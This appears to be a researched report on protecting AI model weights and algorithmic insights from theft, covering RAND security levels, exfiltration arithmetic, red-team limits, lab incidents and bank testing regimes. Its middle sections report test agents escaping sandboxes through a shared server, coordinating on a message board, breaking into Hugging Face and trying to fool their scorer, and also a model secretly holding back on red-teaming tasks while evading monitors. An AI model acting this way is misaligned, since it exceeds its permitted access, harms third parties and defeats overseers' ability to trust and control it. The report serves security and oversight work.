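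RAND pairs each grade with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. At SL2, a lab keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops. At SL3, even authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, the lab keeps the weights, except for copies in use by customers, on a network with no outside connection. The lab also needs two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

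To decide what each security level needs, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. It judged eight probably infeasible for the three weaker grades of attacker but feasible for a state. A company that has planned only for criminals may not have considered those eight.

The other analyses build on this work. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, extended the scale to algorithmic insights and raised the number of attack vectors to 44. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed draft requirements for the top level. Gekker and colleagues used the grades to discuss which attackers red teams can imitate.

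### How the experts reached their judgements

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 report, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six who worked on security for governments. It included an attack vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for nonpublic cases. The experts then scored, on a scale of 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each grade. Because some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, RAND describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion. If a recorded attack contradicted a claim, RAND rejected the claim.

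The 2026 study of insights had 20 participants, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco. They gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale. Eight experts also gave longer interviews. Only one participant took part as an expert in AI research.

The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. About 100 specialists from labs, government and data-centre companies worked on its technical side. The named contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, mainly covers work that a lab must start years in advance, such as secure buildings and specially designed chips.

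Fourteen people at a workshop scored the priorities in the field-wide agenda, and seven others rated how hard each would be to carry out. Individual specialists then wrote the sections. The ranking of red-teaming therefore reflects a group's opinion, but the detailed claims about what red teams can do are the judgement of a few writers.

Expert judgement is useful here because there is so little public data. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. Outsiders can't check this testimony, and the experts' scores, which converged for OC1 to OC3, diverged for OC4 and OC5, the attackers who matter most. In the 2026 study, some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that costly physical protections, such as soundproofed rooms, were worthwhile, but most of those from intelligence work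 considered them essential. The intelligence veterans may know about attacks that the others have never seen, or each profession may overrate the threats it was trained to handle.

The four analyses also have many contributors in common. Sella Nevo co-wrote three of them. Vijay Bolina, a former security chief at Google DeepMind, advised on the 2024 report, co-wrote the agenda and contributed to the draft standard. Agreement among the four analyses is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four separate groups would be.

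Nobody has published evidence that labs at a higher security level suffer fewer thefts. Gekker and colleagues call for studies of whether organisations that score well in security assessments have fewer incidents, and whether different assessors reach the same result. The levels may also become outdated, because they classify attackers by staff and budget. AI tools already speed up the search for software flaws, so ten people in 2026 may be able to do what took many more in 2024.

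The feasibility scores describe a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 defences, so they don't give the probability of theft from any particular lab. The government's selected sample of red-team results can't provide that probability either. The expert analyses are most useful for understanding the structure of the problem, much of which can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

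### One success in many attempts

Because a lab can't recover stolen weights, it needs to know the chance that at least one attempt to steal them succeeds. RAND points out that this chance is higher than the chance that any single attempt succeeds.

For *n* independent attempts that each have a chance *p* of success, the calculation is the same as for system changes that might open a new route:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

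If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 attempts have about a 64% chance of producing at least one theft. A state that ran five OC4 operations a year against one lab would make 20 attempts in four years. A red team with the same 5% chance would fail in 19 out of 20 tests on average, so a test would probably give the lab a clean report even though the lab was more likely than not to lose its weights over those four years.

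Real attempts are not independent, and it matters a great deal how they are related. These invented cases all start with the same 5% chance on the first attempt:

| How the 20 attempts are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Independent | 64% |
| The lab is equally likely to be sound (0% per attempt) or weak (10% per attempt) | 44% |
| There is a 5% chance that the lab has an opening, which every attempt would find | 5% |
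| The attacker learns, adding half a percentage point to its chance after each failure | 87% |

The total falls in the second and third cases because the attempts face the same defences. If one team fails because the weights are on a disconnected network, the next team will probably fail too. The total rises in the last case because a failed attempt can still give the attacker a map of the network, a stolen password or the name of an unhappy employee. The lab also learns from failed attempts, but only from those it notices. CISA's red teams repeatedly went unnoticed for months, so an attacker with a state's resources may well learn faster than the lab does.

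A state could also send phishing emails, bribe a contractor and attack the lab's cloud provider in the same year. RAND warns that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another.

### Why one large file is easier to guard

The weights are very large and a thief has to get them out, which partly offsets the disadvantage to labs of having a single valuable asset. RAND reported in 2024 that some frontier models already took up a terabyte or more. The table uses a two-terabyte file, with a second column for a thief who compresses the file before sending it.

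| Rate at which data can leave | Full file (2 TB) | Compressed copy (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 6 days |
| 5% of the full file a year | 20 years | 5 years |
| 1% of the full file a year | 100 years | 25 years |

The second column applies if the lab stores each weight as 16 bits. RAND warns that a model may still work well if the thief keeps only four bits per weight, which would cut the file to a quarter of its size. To allow for even better compression, RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part of the file is at most a tenth of its actual size.

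At 100 megabytes a second, the lab has less than six hours to notice the copying and stop it. One of the infrastructure operators that CISA tested took hours to respond even to a deliberately obvious data theft. At one megabyte a second, the lab has about three weeks, but the federal agency that missed CISA's team for five months would have given a thief time to copy the whole file six times. If the limit were 5% of the file a year, a thief could have taken about 2% in those five months.

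Thiergart and colleagues base part of their standard on this calculation. They would keep the weights in enclosed parts of the network and physically limit how fast data can leave, which should prevent a theft "even if attempts go undetected". The government's findings about unread alerts and missing logs therefore apply more strongly to a lab whose weights can leave at full speed, and much less to one with a working physical limit.

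An agency with scattered records can't protect itself in this way. If the 60,000 or so State Department emails stolen in the 2023 Microsoft intrusion averaged 100 kilobytes, they came to six gigabytes, or 0.3% of a two-terabyte file. Even the strictest limit in the table would have let them all out within four months. The hackers could also have taken the most interesting emails first, whereas RAND doubts that 1% of a model's weights would be of much use. An agency also has to let thousands of employees send and receive documents, while most people who use a model never need to see its weights.

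The defence has several gaps. The most obvious is that a limit on one copy doesn't protect another, and RAND lists less secure copies among its attack vectors. CISA's teams found forgotten files and servers often enough to suggest that a lab should search for stray copies before relying on the limit. A thief could also carry a disk out of the building. Thiergart and colleagues add to that risk by requiring staff to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, and they admit that this requirement might rule out training a model across several sites.

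Serving customers creates a bigger problem. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the output the lab has to send out. A service that sends its customers two terabytes of text a day breaks that assumption, because it sends out as much data as the weight file contains. The lab would then need hardware that can send out answers but not weights. Even that wouldn't prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the answers and reproduces some of the original's abilities without access to the weights.

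The limits also have to cap the total taken through all accounts combined. RAND suggests a total of less than 1% of the weights a year at SL3, but its example gives each approved researcher a gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes a year, and would have enough for the compressed copy in ten months. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. A lab could settle part of that argument for itself by measuring how much data its researchers need to take out.

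### Insights are small and scattered

This arithmetic doesn't help protect algorithmic insights. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a three-kilobyte page describing a new training method would leave the network in about five seconds, and someone could also take it out without using the network.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues took 38 of their 44 attack vectors from the earlier report. The six new ones include former employees who take knowledge with them, skilled questioners who draw information out of researchers in conversation, and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts considered several attacks on insights feasible even for OC1, including exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems, which depends more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

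As a defence, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing the knowledge so that no single person or account has all of it. At the lower levels, this means sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the highest level, nobody could belong to two of the most sensitive groups, researchers would face limits on travel, and some might have to live on site. They acknowledge that this suits AI research badly, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. A company that competes for researchers would probably find such rules even harder to impose than an intelligence agency does.

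An AI lab protecting its insights is therefore in much the same position as a government agency. The findings about shared drives, excessive permissions and helpful employees apply directly, and the lab loses the advantage of having one large file to protect. A lab could sensibly hold its weights and insights to different standards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second. But strong protection for the weights won't help much against a thief who can build a similar model from the insights.

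### Which attackers a red team can imitate

Gekker and colleagues write that labs can generally buy red-team tests that imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though often at a high price. They add that no commercial service can fully imitate OC5, so a commercial test gives a lab little assurance against the most capable states. The group includes people from Irregular, which sells such tests. Irregular has no obvious interest in admitting the limits of its tests, but it does have an interest in the proposed remedy, a specification for larger and more demanding tests.

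They also suggest that government-run teams can do better than commercial ones because they can draw on intelligence about real attackers, but they don't compare the results of government and commercial tests. The suggestion is plausible, since a team that knows which tools a foreign service used last month can copy them, but the public record gives reasons for doubt.

One reason is scale. Even if all 25 members of the NSA's team in Eligible Receiver 97 worked full time on the preparation and the attack, their effort would total fewer than eight person-years. An OC4 operation involves about 100 person-years, and an OC5 operation at least 2,000. The Pentagon's more recent red teams have also been short of skilled staff.

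Another reason is secrecy. The US government presumably employs people who can run OC5 operations, but they don't necessarily test its networks. Such operations may rely on software flaws that nobody else has discovered. RAND notes that an attacker risks exposing such a flaw by using it, after which it may stop working everywhere else. A government would therefore have good reason not to risk exposing its best secrets in a test. Government teams probably know more about state attackers than commercial teams do, but there is no public evidence that they reproduce a top-priority operation.

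Testers can partly make up for this by starting with the access and knowledge a state might obtain. Gekker and colleagues propose giving the red team an employee's login, the network access an unknown flaw might give, entry to the buildings and full knowledge of how the system works. RAND would have testers attack each layer of defence separately and count the failure of any one layer as a failure of the whole system. If a team that starts past three of a lab's four layers can't reach the weights, the lab learns something about the fourth that an ordinary test might never reveal. Even so, the team can't use a method that none of its members knows.

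### What success and failure can prove

RAND defines each grade of attacker as having all the abilities of the grades below it. So if a weaker team reaches the weights, a state could do so too from the same starting point, and a state might succeed even where the weaker team fails.

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that a state could steal its weights. It hires a red team that would reach a dummy file 30% of the time if the lab is vulnerable to a state, and never if it isn't. If the team succeeds, the lab knows it is vulnerable. If the team fails, the chance that the lab is vulnerable falls only to 41%. If a much stronger team, which would succeed 90% of the time at a vulnerable lab, failed instead, the chance would fall to 9%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a lab should care about the strength of its testers mainly when the testers fail.

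The same reasoning applies to the government's published results. The two-person team that took over a weapon system in a day was closer to OC1 or OC2 than to a state in its size and the time it spent, although the testers may have been more skilled and may have had help getting started. A state could do at least as much as such teams did, so a lab with the same weaknesses should expect a state to find them.

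### Whether the highest level is attainable

A lab might reasonably ask why it should test itself against attackers it can't stop. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and some of its experts believed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. The experts disagree too widely to treat either view as established.

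The SL5 Task Force is more optimistic. It wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. But Thiergart and colleagues list several problems they haven't solved. They don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state, or whether a lab can reliably detect data designed to corrupt its models. Their network has no outside connections and is meant mainly for a lab whose best model does AI research internally. A lab that wants to sell that model online would need a different solution for the copies its customers use.

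Even if SL5 proves unattainable, a lab can benefit from getting closer to it. In the example with 20 independent attempts, cutting each attempt's chance of success from 5% to 1% cuts the chance that at least one succeeds from 64% to 18%. Better defences also force a state to use more people and rarer methods, and it can run only a few operations of that kind. RAND's definition of SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority attacks. Red teams can help a lab move towards that standard by finding the easiest remaining route to the weights, but they can't certify that the lab has met it.

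### How long stolen weights stay valuable

The weights may also not be worth such effort, since a better model could soon replace them. RAND concedes part of this point, since it sees no value in guarding copies of a model its developer has already released to the public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give their owners an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may stay valuable for years.

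If stolen weights do lose value quickly, limits on copying become more useful. Suppose a model's value to a thief halves every six months. A model stolen over 23 days would still have about 92% of its original value, while a compressed copy that took five years to steal under the 5% limit would have about 0.1%. A lab may therefore only need to delay a theft until the model is obsolete.

This works better for commercial value than for the danger of misuse. A model that can help someone attack a power company doesn't become less capable when its developer releases a new one, although the power company may have improved its defences by then. Gekker and colleagues point out that anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's safeguards with relatively few training examples. The developer can't withdraw or update a stolen copy. A few months' use of a very capable model may also be worth a great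 deal to a state, especially if it can speed up the state's own AI research. A lab should therefore estimate separately how quickly a model's danger and its commercial value fade, and set its copying limits by whichever takes longer.

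## Incidents and security tests at AI developers

Labs have almost no record of past thefts from which to estimate how likely someone is to steal their weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. Smaller incidents and a few published tests are better evidence of whether labs share the government's weaknesses.

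### Thefts that nobody would hear about

In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the French lab Mistral acknowledged that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model. Both labs had already given the weights to outsiders, so these leaks are weak evidence of how well labs guard weights they don't share.

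The public hears about a theft only if someone notices it and discloses it. Suppose labs notice half of all thefts and disclose half of those. Each theft then has a 25% chance of becoming public. If three had taken place, there would be a 42% chance (0.75³) that the public had heard of none. These rates are invented, and labs may notice fewer than half of thefts, given how long CISA's red teams went unnoticed. A criminal who tried to sell a stolen model might give the theft away, but a state would have good reason to keep quiet. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that labs are secure, though it isn't evidence of hidden thefts.

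### Break-ins, insiders and exposed keys

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public. The Times did not report how the hacker got in, so we can't match the cause to one that CISA found. The harm is the kind RAND describes for algorithmic insights, because the hacker took useful knowledge from ordinary conversations.

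The best-documented insider case comes from Google. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former software engineer there, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to his personal cloud account over about a year. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, which made it look as though Ding was at work while he was in China.

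This case partly matches the government findings. Nobody stopped the uploads at the time, and a colleague agreed to a small request, much like the person who gave away a password in Eligible Receiver. But Ding's job involved the software described in the documents he stole, so stricter permissions might not have prevented the theft. Google's activity records also went back far enough to reconstruct the uploads months later. The federal agency that kept many of its logs for only 60 to 90 days could not have done that.

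Other incidents at labs and their suppliers had simpler causes:

| Incident | Immediate cause | Similar government finding |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of internal data (reported September 2023) | A link for sharing some files opened a whole storage account | Excessive permissions |
| Russian state hackers read Microsoft executives' email (disclosed January 2024) | An old test account with a guessable password, and an application with too many rights | Forgotten accounts and excessive permissions |
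| The Chinese lab DeepSeek left a database of chat logs open to the internet (January 2025) | No password | Missing and default passwords |
| A developer at xAI published a key to the company's private models (reported May 2025) | A key left in public code, which still worked about two months after an outside warning | Exposed keys and slow repairs |
| An attacker took names and email addresses of OpenAI customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company (November 2025) | A break-in at a supplier | Trust between connected organisations |
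| Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (March 2026) | A mistake in packaging a release | None |

All but the last of these six incidents resemble something that government testers found. But the way such incidents are discovered makes a resemblance more likely. Outside researchers, who found three of the six, scan the internet for exposed keys and open databases. They can't see whether a lab's analysts read its alerts. That evidence has to come from inside a lab, and OpenAI published a good deal of it in August 2026.

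### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks. The agents ran inside sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated from the internet and the rest of the network. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

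The agents got out through a server inside OpenAI's network that supplied them with software packages. Many research workloads shared the same login for it. During earlier training runs, agents that lacked a file or an internet connection began leaving notes on the server for other agents, and the notes grew into a message board that OpenAI had not planned. In July, agents set up a new board and exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet, where they found login details that some Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed.

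Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and at least some of those probably have no solution. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

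The agents ran their own code on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for several internal services. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one unit to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. CISA's team needed about two weeks to take over a domain controller at one infrastructure operator, but it was trying to avoid detection.

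OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents' reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI had apparently never built such a check.

### Missed chances to stop the agents

OpenAI had several opportunities to intervene before its agents reached Hugging Face:

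| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the package server failed, staff found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it, and took it offline |
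| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert drew staff to unusual activity on OpenAI's own network |
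| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and began to contain them |

According to Fortune (2026), one of the technical report's main points is that OpenAI was unaware of the attack. The company learned of its agents' role seven days after the main intrusion ended and 23 days after the June alert.

The staff who handled that alert did better than the analysts at CISA's government organisation, who dismissed real alerts as false. The staff read the alert and traced the activity to the right test, but they let the test run, perhaps because people expect strange behaviour from a hacking test. GAO described a similar problem with a weapon system that crashed so often that a red team could reboot it without arousing suspicion. An intruder can go unnoticed more easily at a lab that runs many such tests.

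The knowledge was also split between teams. One team had seen a message board in May, but according to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance. Similarly, a system administrator at CISA's federal agency investigated an intrusion for weeks without the security centre knowing.

The isolation failed because the sandboxes, which had no direct internet access, could reach a shared server that did. A tester who checked only whether a sandbox could open a web page would have reported that the isolation worked. CISA's red team used a similar indirect route when it reached other organisations through the federal agency's trusted connections.

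OpenAI's first repair was incomplete. On 5 and 6 July its staff removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the routes they knew about, but agents got around the new restrictions within two days. On 19 July agents running a different internal model found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the server. Agents also spread through part of OpenAI's research network that day. One group exploited a recently published flaw on a machine that OpenAI had not yet patched.

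The main difference from the government cases is that the agents used several previously unknown flaws. CISA's teams relied mostly on known flaws, forgotten passwords and tricked employees. Faster patching would not have closed the agents' first route to the internet, because no patch existed. Stricter separation between the sandboxes and the shared server could have made those flaws much less useful.

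Most of this evidence about detection comes from OpenAI, which failed to detect the agents. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues write that the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, so their work offers little independent evidence about the decision to let the test continue.

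The investigators' evidence about the agents is stronger but also has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and collected about 1,300 very long transcripts, which they had to analyse largely with AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it cut nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They accepted no payment, only about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. They also admit that they considered how their wording might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

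### An AI system as the insider

The government tests mostly imitate an outsider, or an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. OpenAI's agents did not need to pose as anyone, because the company had put them on its own machines, given them a login and asked them to break into software. RAND's scale includes insiders, but its example is a single disgruntled researcher with only their own knowledge. OpenAI could start thousands of agents in a day. Each could post what it found for others to use, and stopping an agent did not remove what it had shared.

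A lab also has advantages over an AI insider that no employer has over a human one. Staff can read the reasoning an agent writes as it works. OpenAI found that its agents were highly explicit in this reasoning about their attempts to deceive the test's scorer. A lab can also shut down every copy of a model if it knows where they all are. By 23 July, OpenAI had recorded all workloads using the research model's family as shut down, but it found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July.

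Written reasoning and activity logs help only if the agent can't falsify them. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had disguised some commands in roughly 7% of them, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its scorers and monitors see. The two accounts may concern different records or different attempts. Either way, a lab has good reason to record an agent's commands on a machine the agent can't reach.

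OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused on the uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model had tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

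The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. In the most serious cases, staff who can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes should pause the work. An agent copying weights at 100 megabytes a second could take 360 gigabytes in that hour, which is 18% of a two-terabyte file or 72% of a copy compressed to 500 gigabytes. A limit on how fast data can leave would therefore still be useful.

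OpenAI says its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That was an easy test to pass, because the company already knew what the agents had done. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that outside evaluators from METR and Redwood found ways for agents to avoid the monitoring. According to METR, the system must withstand "deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from OpenAI's own agents.

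The incident is also weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. In OpenAI's later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the company added the instructions and software it uses in its public products. But labs turn safeguards off whenever they want to measure a model's full abilities, so the conditions of July 2026 will recur.

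Anthropic and Meta were affected as well as OpenAI. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes separate incidents in which test environments mistakenly gave their models access to real systems. It also reports that Irregular, whose staff helped to rank red-teaming specifications as a priority, misconfigured some evaluations, which gave models access to the internet. The argument for better specifications may be right, but a lab that hires outside testers is also exposed to their mistakes.

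METR has counted 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. The 44 cases include minor deceptions as well as serious break-ins, so the figure isn't a count of intrusions, and it may be too low. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Bloomberg, in an article carried by Claims Journal, that there may be victims nobody knows about.

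A human red team could test for this kind of insider without waiting for an agent to misbehave. The lab would give the testers exactly what an agent gets, including its sandbox, login and access to shared servers, and ask them to reach the internet or a dummy weight file. This resembles DOT&E's practice of starting red teams inside a network, except that the testers would have an agent's access rights instead of an employee's.

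### Security tests that labs have described

Some tests have examined labs' products more than the networks that hold their model weights. In July 2025 OpenAI worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI systems, to look for security flaws in agent products such as ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's experts found new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI reported fixing. The project shows that a lab will voluntarily work with government testers, but OpenAI called it a preliminary step, and a product can be secure even if the network it runs on is not.

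OpenAI's largest published internal effort covered much more of the company. *The defender's window is closing* describes how OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people to find and fix flaws across more than 100 service areas with the help of its own models. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. OpenAI started much faster than the weapons programme that had fixed 1 of 20 known flaws, but it does not say how many flaws it found in total, so outsiders can't calculate what share it repaired.

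AI agents reproduced only 19.5% of the suspected flaws on running software, and 37% of the findings were duplicates. Early in the sprint, staff often had to work out by hand which team owned a system. They later automated much of this, and teams accepted 90.6% of the assignments. CISA's government organisation also had trouble identifying owners, a problem the lab appears to have reduced.

Follow-up checks also found that some repairs engineers had approved were not running on OpenAI's machines. An engineer could have marked a flaw as fixed while an intruder could still use it. GAO found a similar gap between planned and completed repairs at one weapons programme. OpenAI's experience supports retesting after every important repair, even at a company that controls its own software.

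In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had strengthened the isolation of its training and evaluation systems and used its strongest models to red-team the boundaries. The following month, OpenAI announced another security sprint, in which researchers from the outside firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. The announcement does not specify how much access Cathedral will have or whether it may publish its findings.

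Outsiders can learn less from these tests than from CISA's case reports, because CISA writes its own account of what its team did, while a lab usually decides both what to test and what to publish. The lab can also wait until it has fixed the flaws, or publish nothing. METR and Redwood's test of how OpenAI monitors its agents comes closest to an independent case report, but it did not examine whether a foreign state could steal the company's model weights.

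OpenAI's weaknesses are unusually visible because it disclosed them, and they may be no worse than other labs'. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some developers have promised to secure their model weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. If a lab publishes nothing about its security tests, outsiders can't tell whether it has passed demanding tests, failed them or never held any. The public record is therefore good evidence that the government's findings can apply at a leading lab, but it doesn't show how many labs have the same problems.

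### When the tester is also an AI model

Labs increasingly use their own models as testers, which helps with the shortage of skilled people that the Pentagon has faced. Models can also keep up with systems that change quickly, because they can examine every new release. But the lab has to trust that the model is testing as well as it can.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that one of OpenAI's models quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. A human tester can also be lazy or dishonest, but a lab may use copies of one model for hundreds of tests, and all the copies could hold back in the same way.

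Holding back matters most when a test finds nothing. In the earlier example, a strong team would succeed 90% of the time at a vulnerable lab, so its failure cut the chance that the lab was vulnerable from 50% to 9%. If the tester is a model that secretly holds back in a third of its tests, its success rate at a vulnerable lab drops to 60%, and its failure cuts that chance only to 29%.

A lab could check for this by planting flaws it knows the model can find and counting how many the model reports. The flaws would have to look natural, since a model that recognised them as planted could report only those. The lab could also have human testers or a different company's model test some of the same systems.

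## Rules and programmes for testing private companies

OpenAI let outside investigators examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but on its own terms. A company can set the terms because it owns the systems. A federal agency has much less choice, since the law lets CISA test it without notice or permission.

### What private ownership changes

In most countries, a red team that breaks into a company's computers without the owner's consent commits a crime, whatever its motives. A government therefore needs an AI lab's agreement, or a legal power, both to test the lab and to see the results. If the tests find a flaw, officials can usually only advise the company to fix it, because they lack a general's power to order the repair.

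The lab has to pay the testers, take senior staff off other work to supervise them, and fix the weaknesses they find, perhaps while it is trying to finish a new model. It may also fear that a thief could use a leaked copy of the report, that customers could leave because of the findings, or that a plaintiff's lawyer could use the report to show that managers knew about a weakness before a theft.

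Public ownership doesn't guarantee repairs either. The weapons programme that had fixed only 1 of 20 known flaws belonged to the Pentagon, although it depended on a contractor. Ownership has little effect on most of the weaknesses that government testers found, such as forgotten passwords, which work equally well on public and private networks. It mainly affects whether outsiders learn about a weakness and can insist that someone fix it.

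Testing a bank raises the same problems as testing an AI lab, because both are private companies with secrets to protect and customers to lose. Regulators have still managed to have banks tested, using threat-led penetration tests. In these tests, a red team attacks a firm's live systems under a regulator's oversight, drawing on intelligence about the firm's real attackers.

### How Britain tests its banks

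Britain has run such tests since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST, which covers important banks, insurers and other financial firms. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a regulator can request a test as part of its normal supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also ask for one.

The firm hires and pays two kinds of specialist, who must come from companies accredited for the scheme. One studies who might attack the firm and how, and the other carries out a simulated attack. A small group of the firm's senior staff manages the test and keeps it secret from everyone else at the firm, including the people who watch for intrusions.

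According to the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*, the regulator first identifies the services that matter most to customers or the financial system. The firm then proposes the computer systems behind those services as targets, and the two sides agree on what the testers should try to do to them. A firm could use this stage to steer testers away from its weakest systems. The testers therefore have to tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of doing this, warning its security staff about the test or pressing for a more favourable report. The firm must tell CREST, the industry body that certifies the testers, if they manipulate the results.

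The attack takes place on live systems unless there is a legal or ethical obstacle. The managing group can halt the attack at any time if it might damage a system or interrupt a service. The group can also let the testers reach a position from which they could destroy data, and stop them there. If the specialists find a serious flaw while they are still gathering intelligence, they must tell the firm immediately. The firm can repair the flaw, and the testers can later act as if it were still open to learn what an attacker could have reached through it. An AI lab could copy this rule so that it doesn't have to choose between leaving a dangerous flaw open for months and losing part of the test.

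The intelligence work takes about ten weeks and the attack phase about 14. With preparation and follow-up, the average project lasts nine to 12 months. The regulator can ask for every draft and final report, but the firm first removes personal information and technical details such as system names and internet addresses. The regulator then supervises the repairs.

### What the European Union requires

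The EU's scheme was voluntary at first. The Dutch central bank (DNB) introduced a national framework in 2016, and two years later the European Central Bank (ECB) used it as the basis for TIBER-EU, a common European method. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes the tests compulsory for selected firms at least once every three years. About 80 banking groups have been told they must take part, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026).

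The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) cover banks that regulators consider systemically important, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, unless an authority decides that a test isn't justified. Authorities therefore choose firms largely by the damage their failure would do. CISA tests infrastructure operators only when they ask. A rule like the EU's could select the AI labs with the most capable models, including those that wouldn't volunteer.

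The largest banks must use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. With one test every three years, a firm could go nine years between outside tests. The specialists who gather the intelligence must always come from outside the firm.

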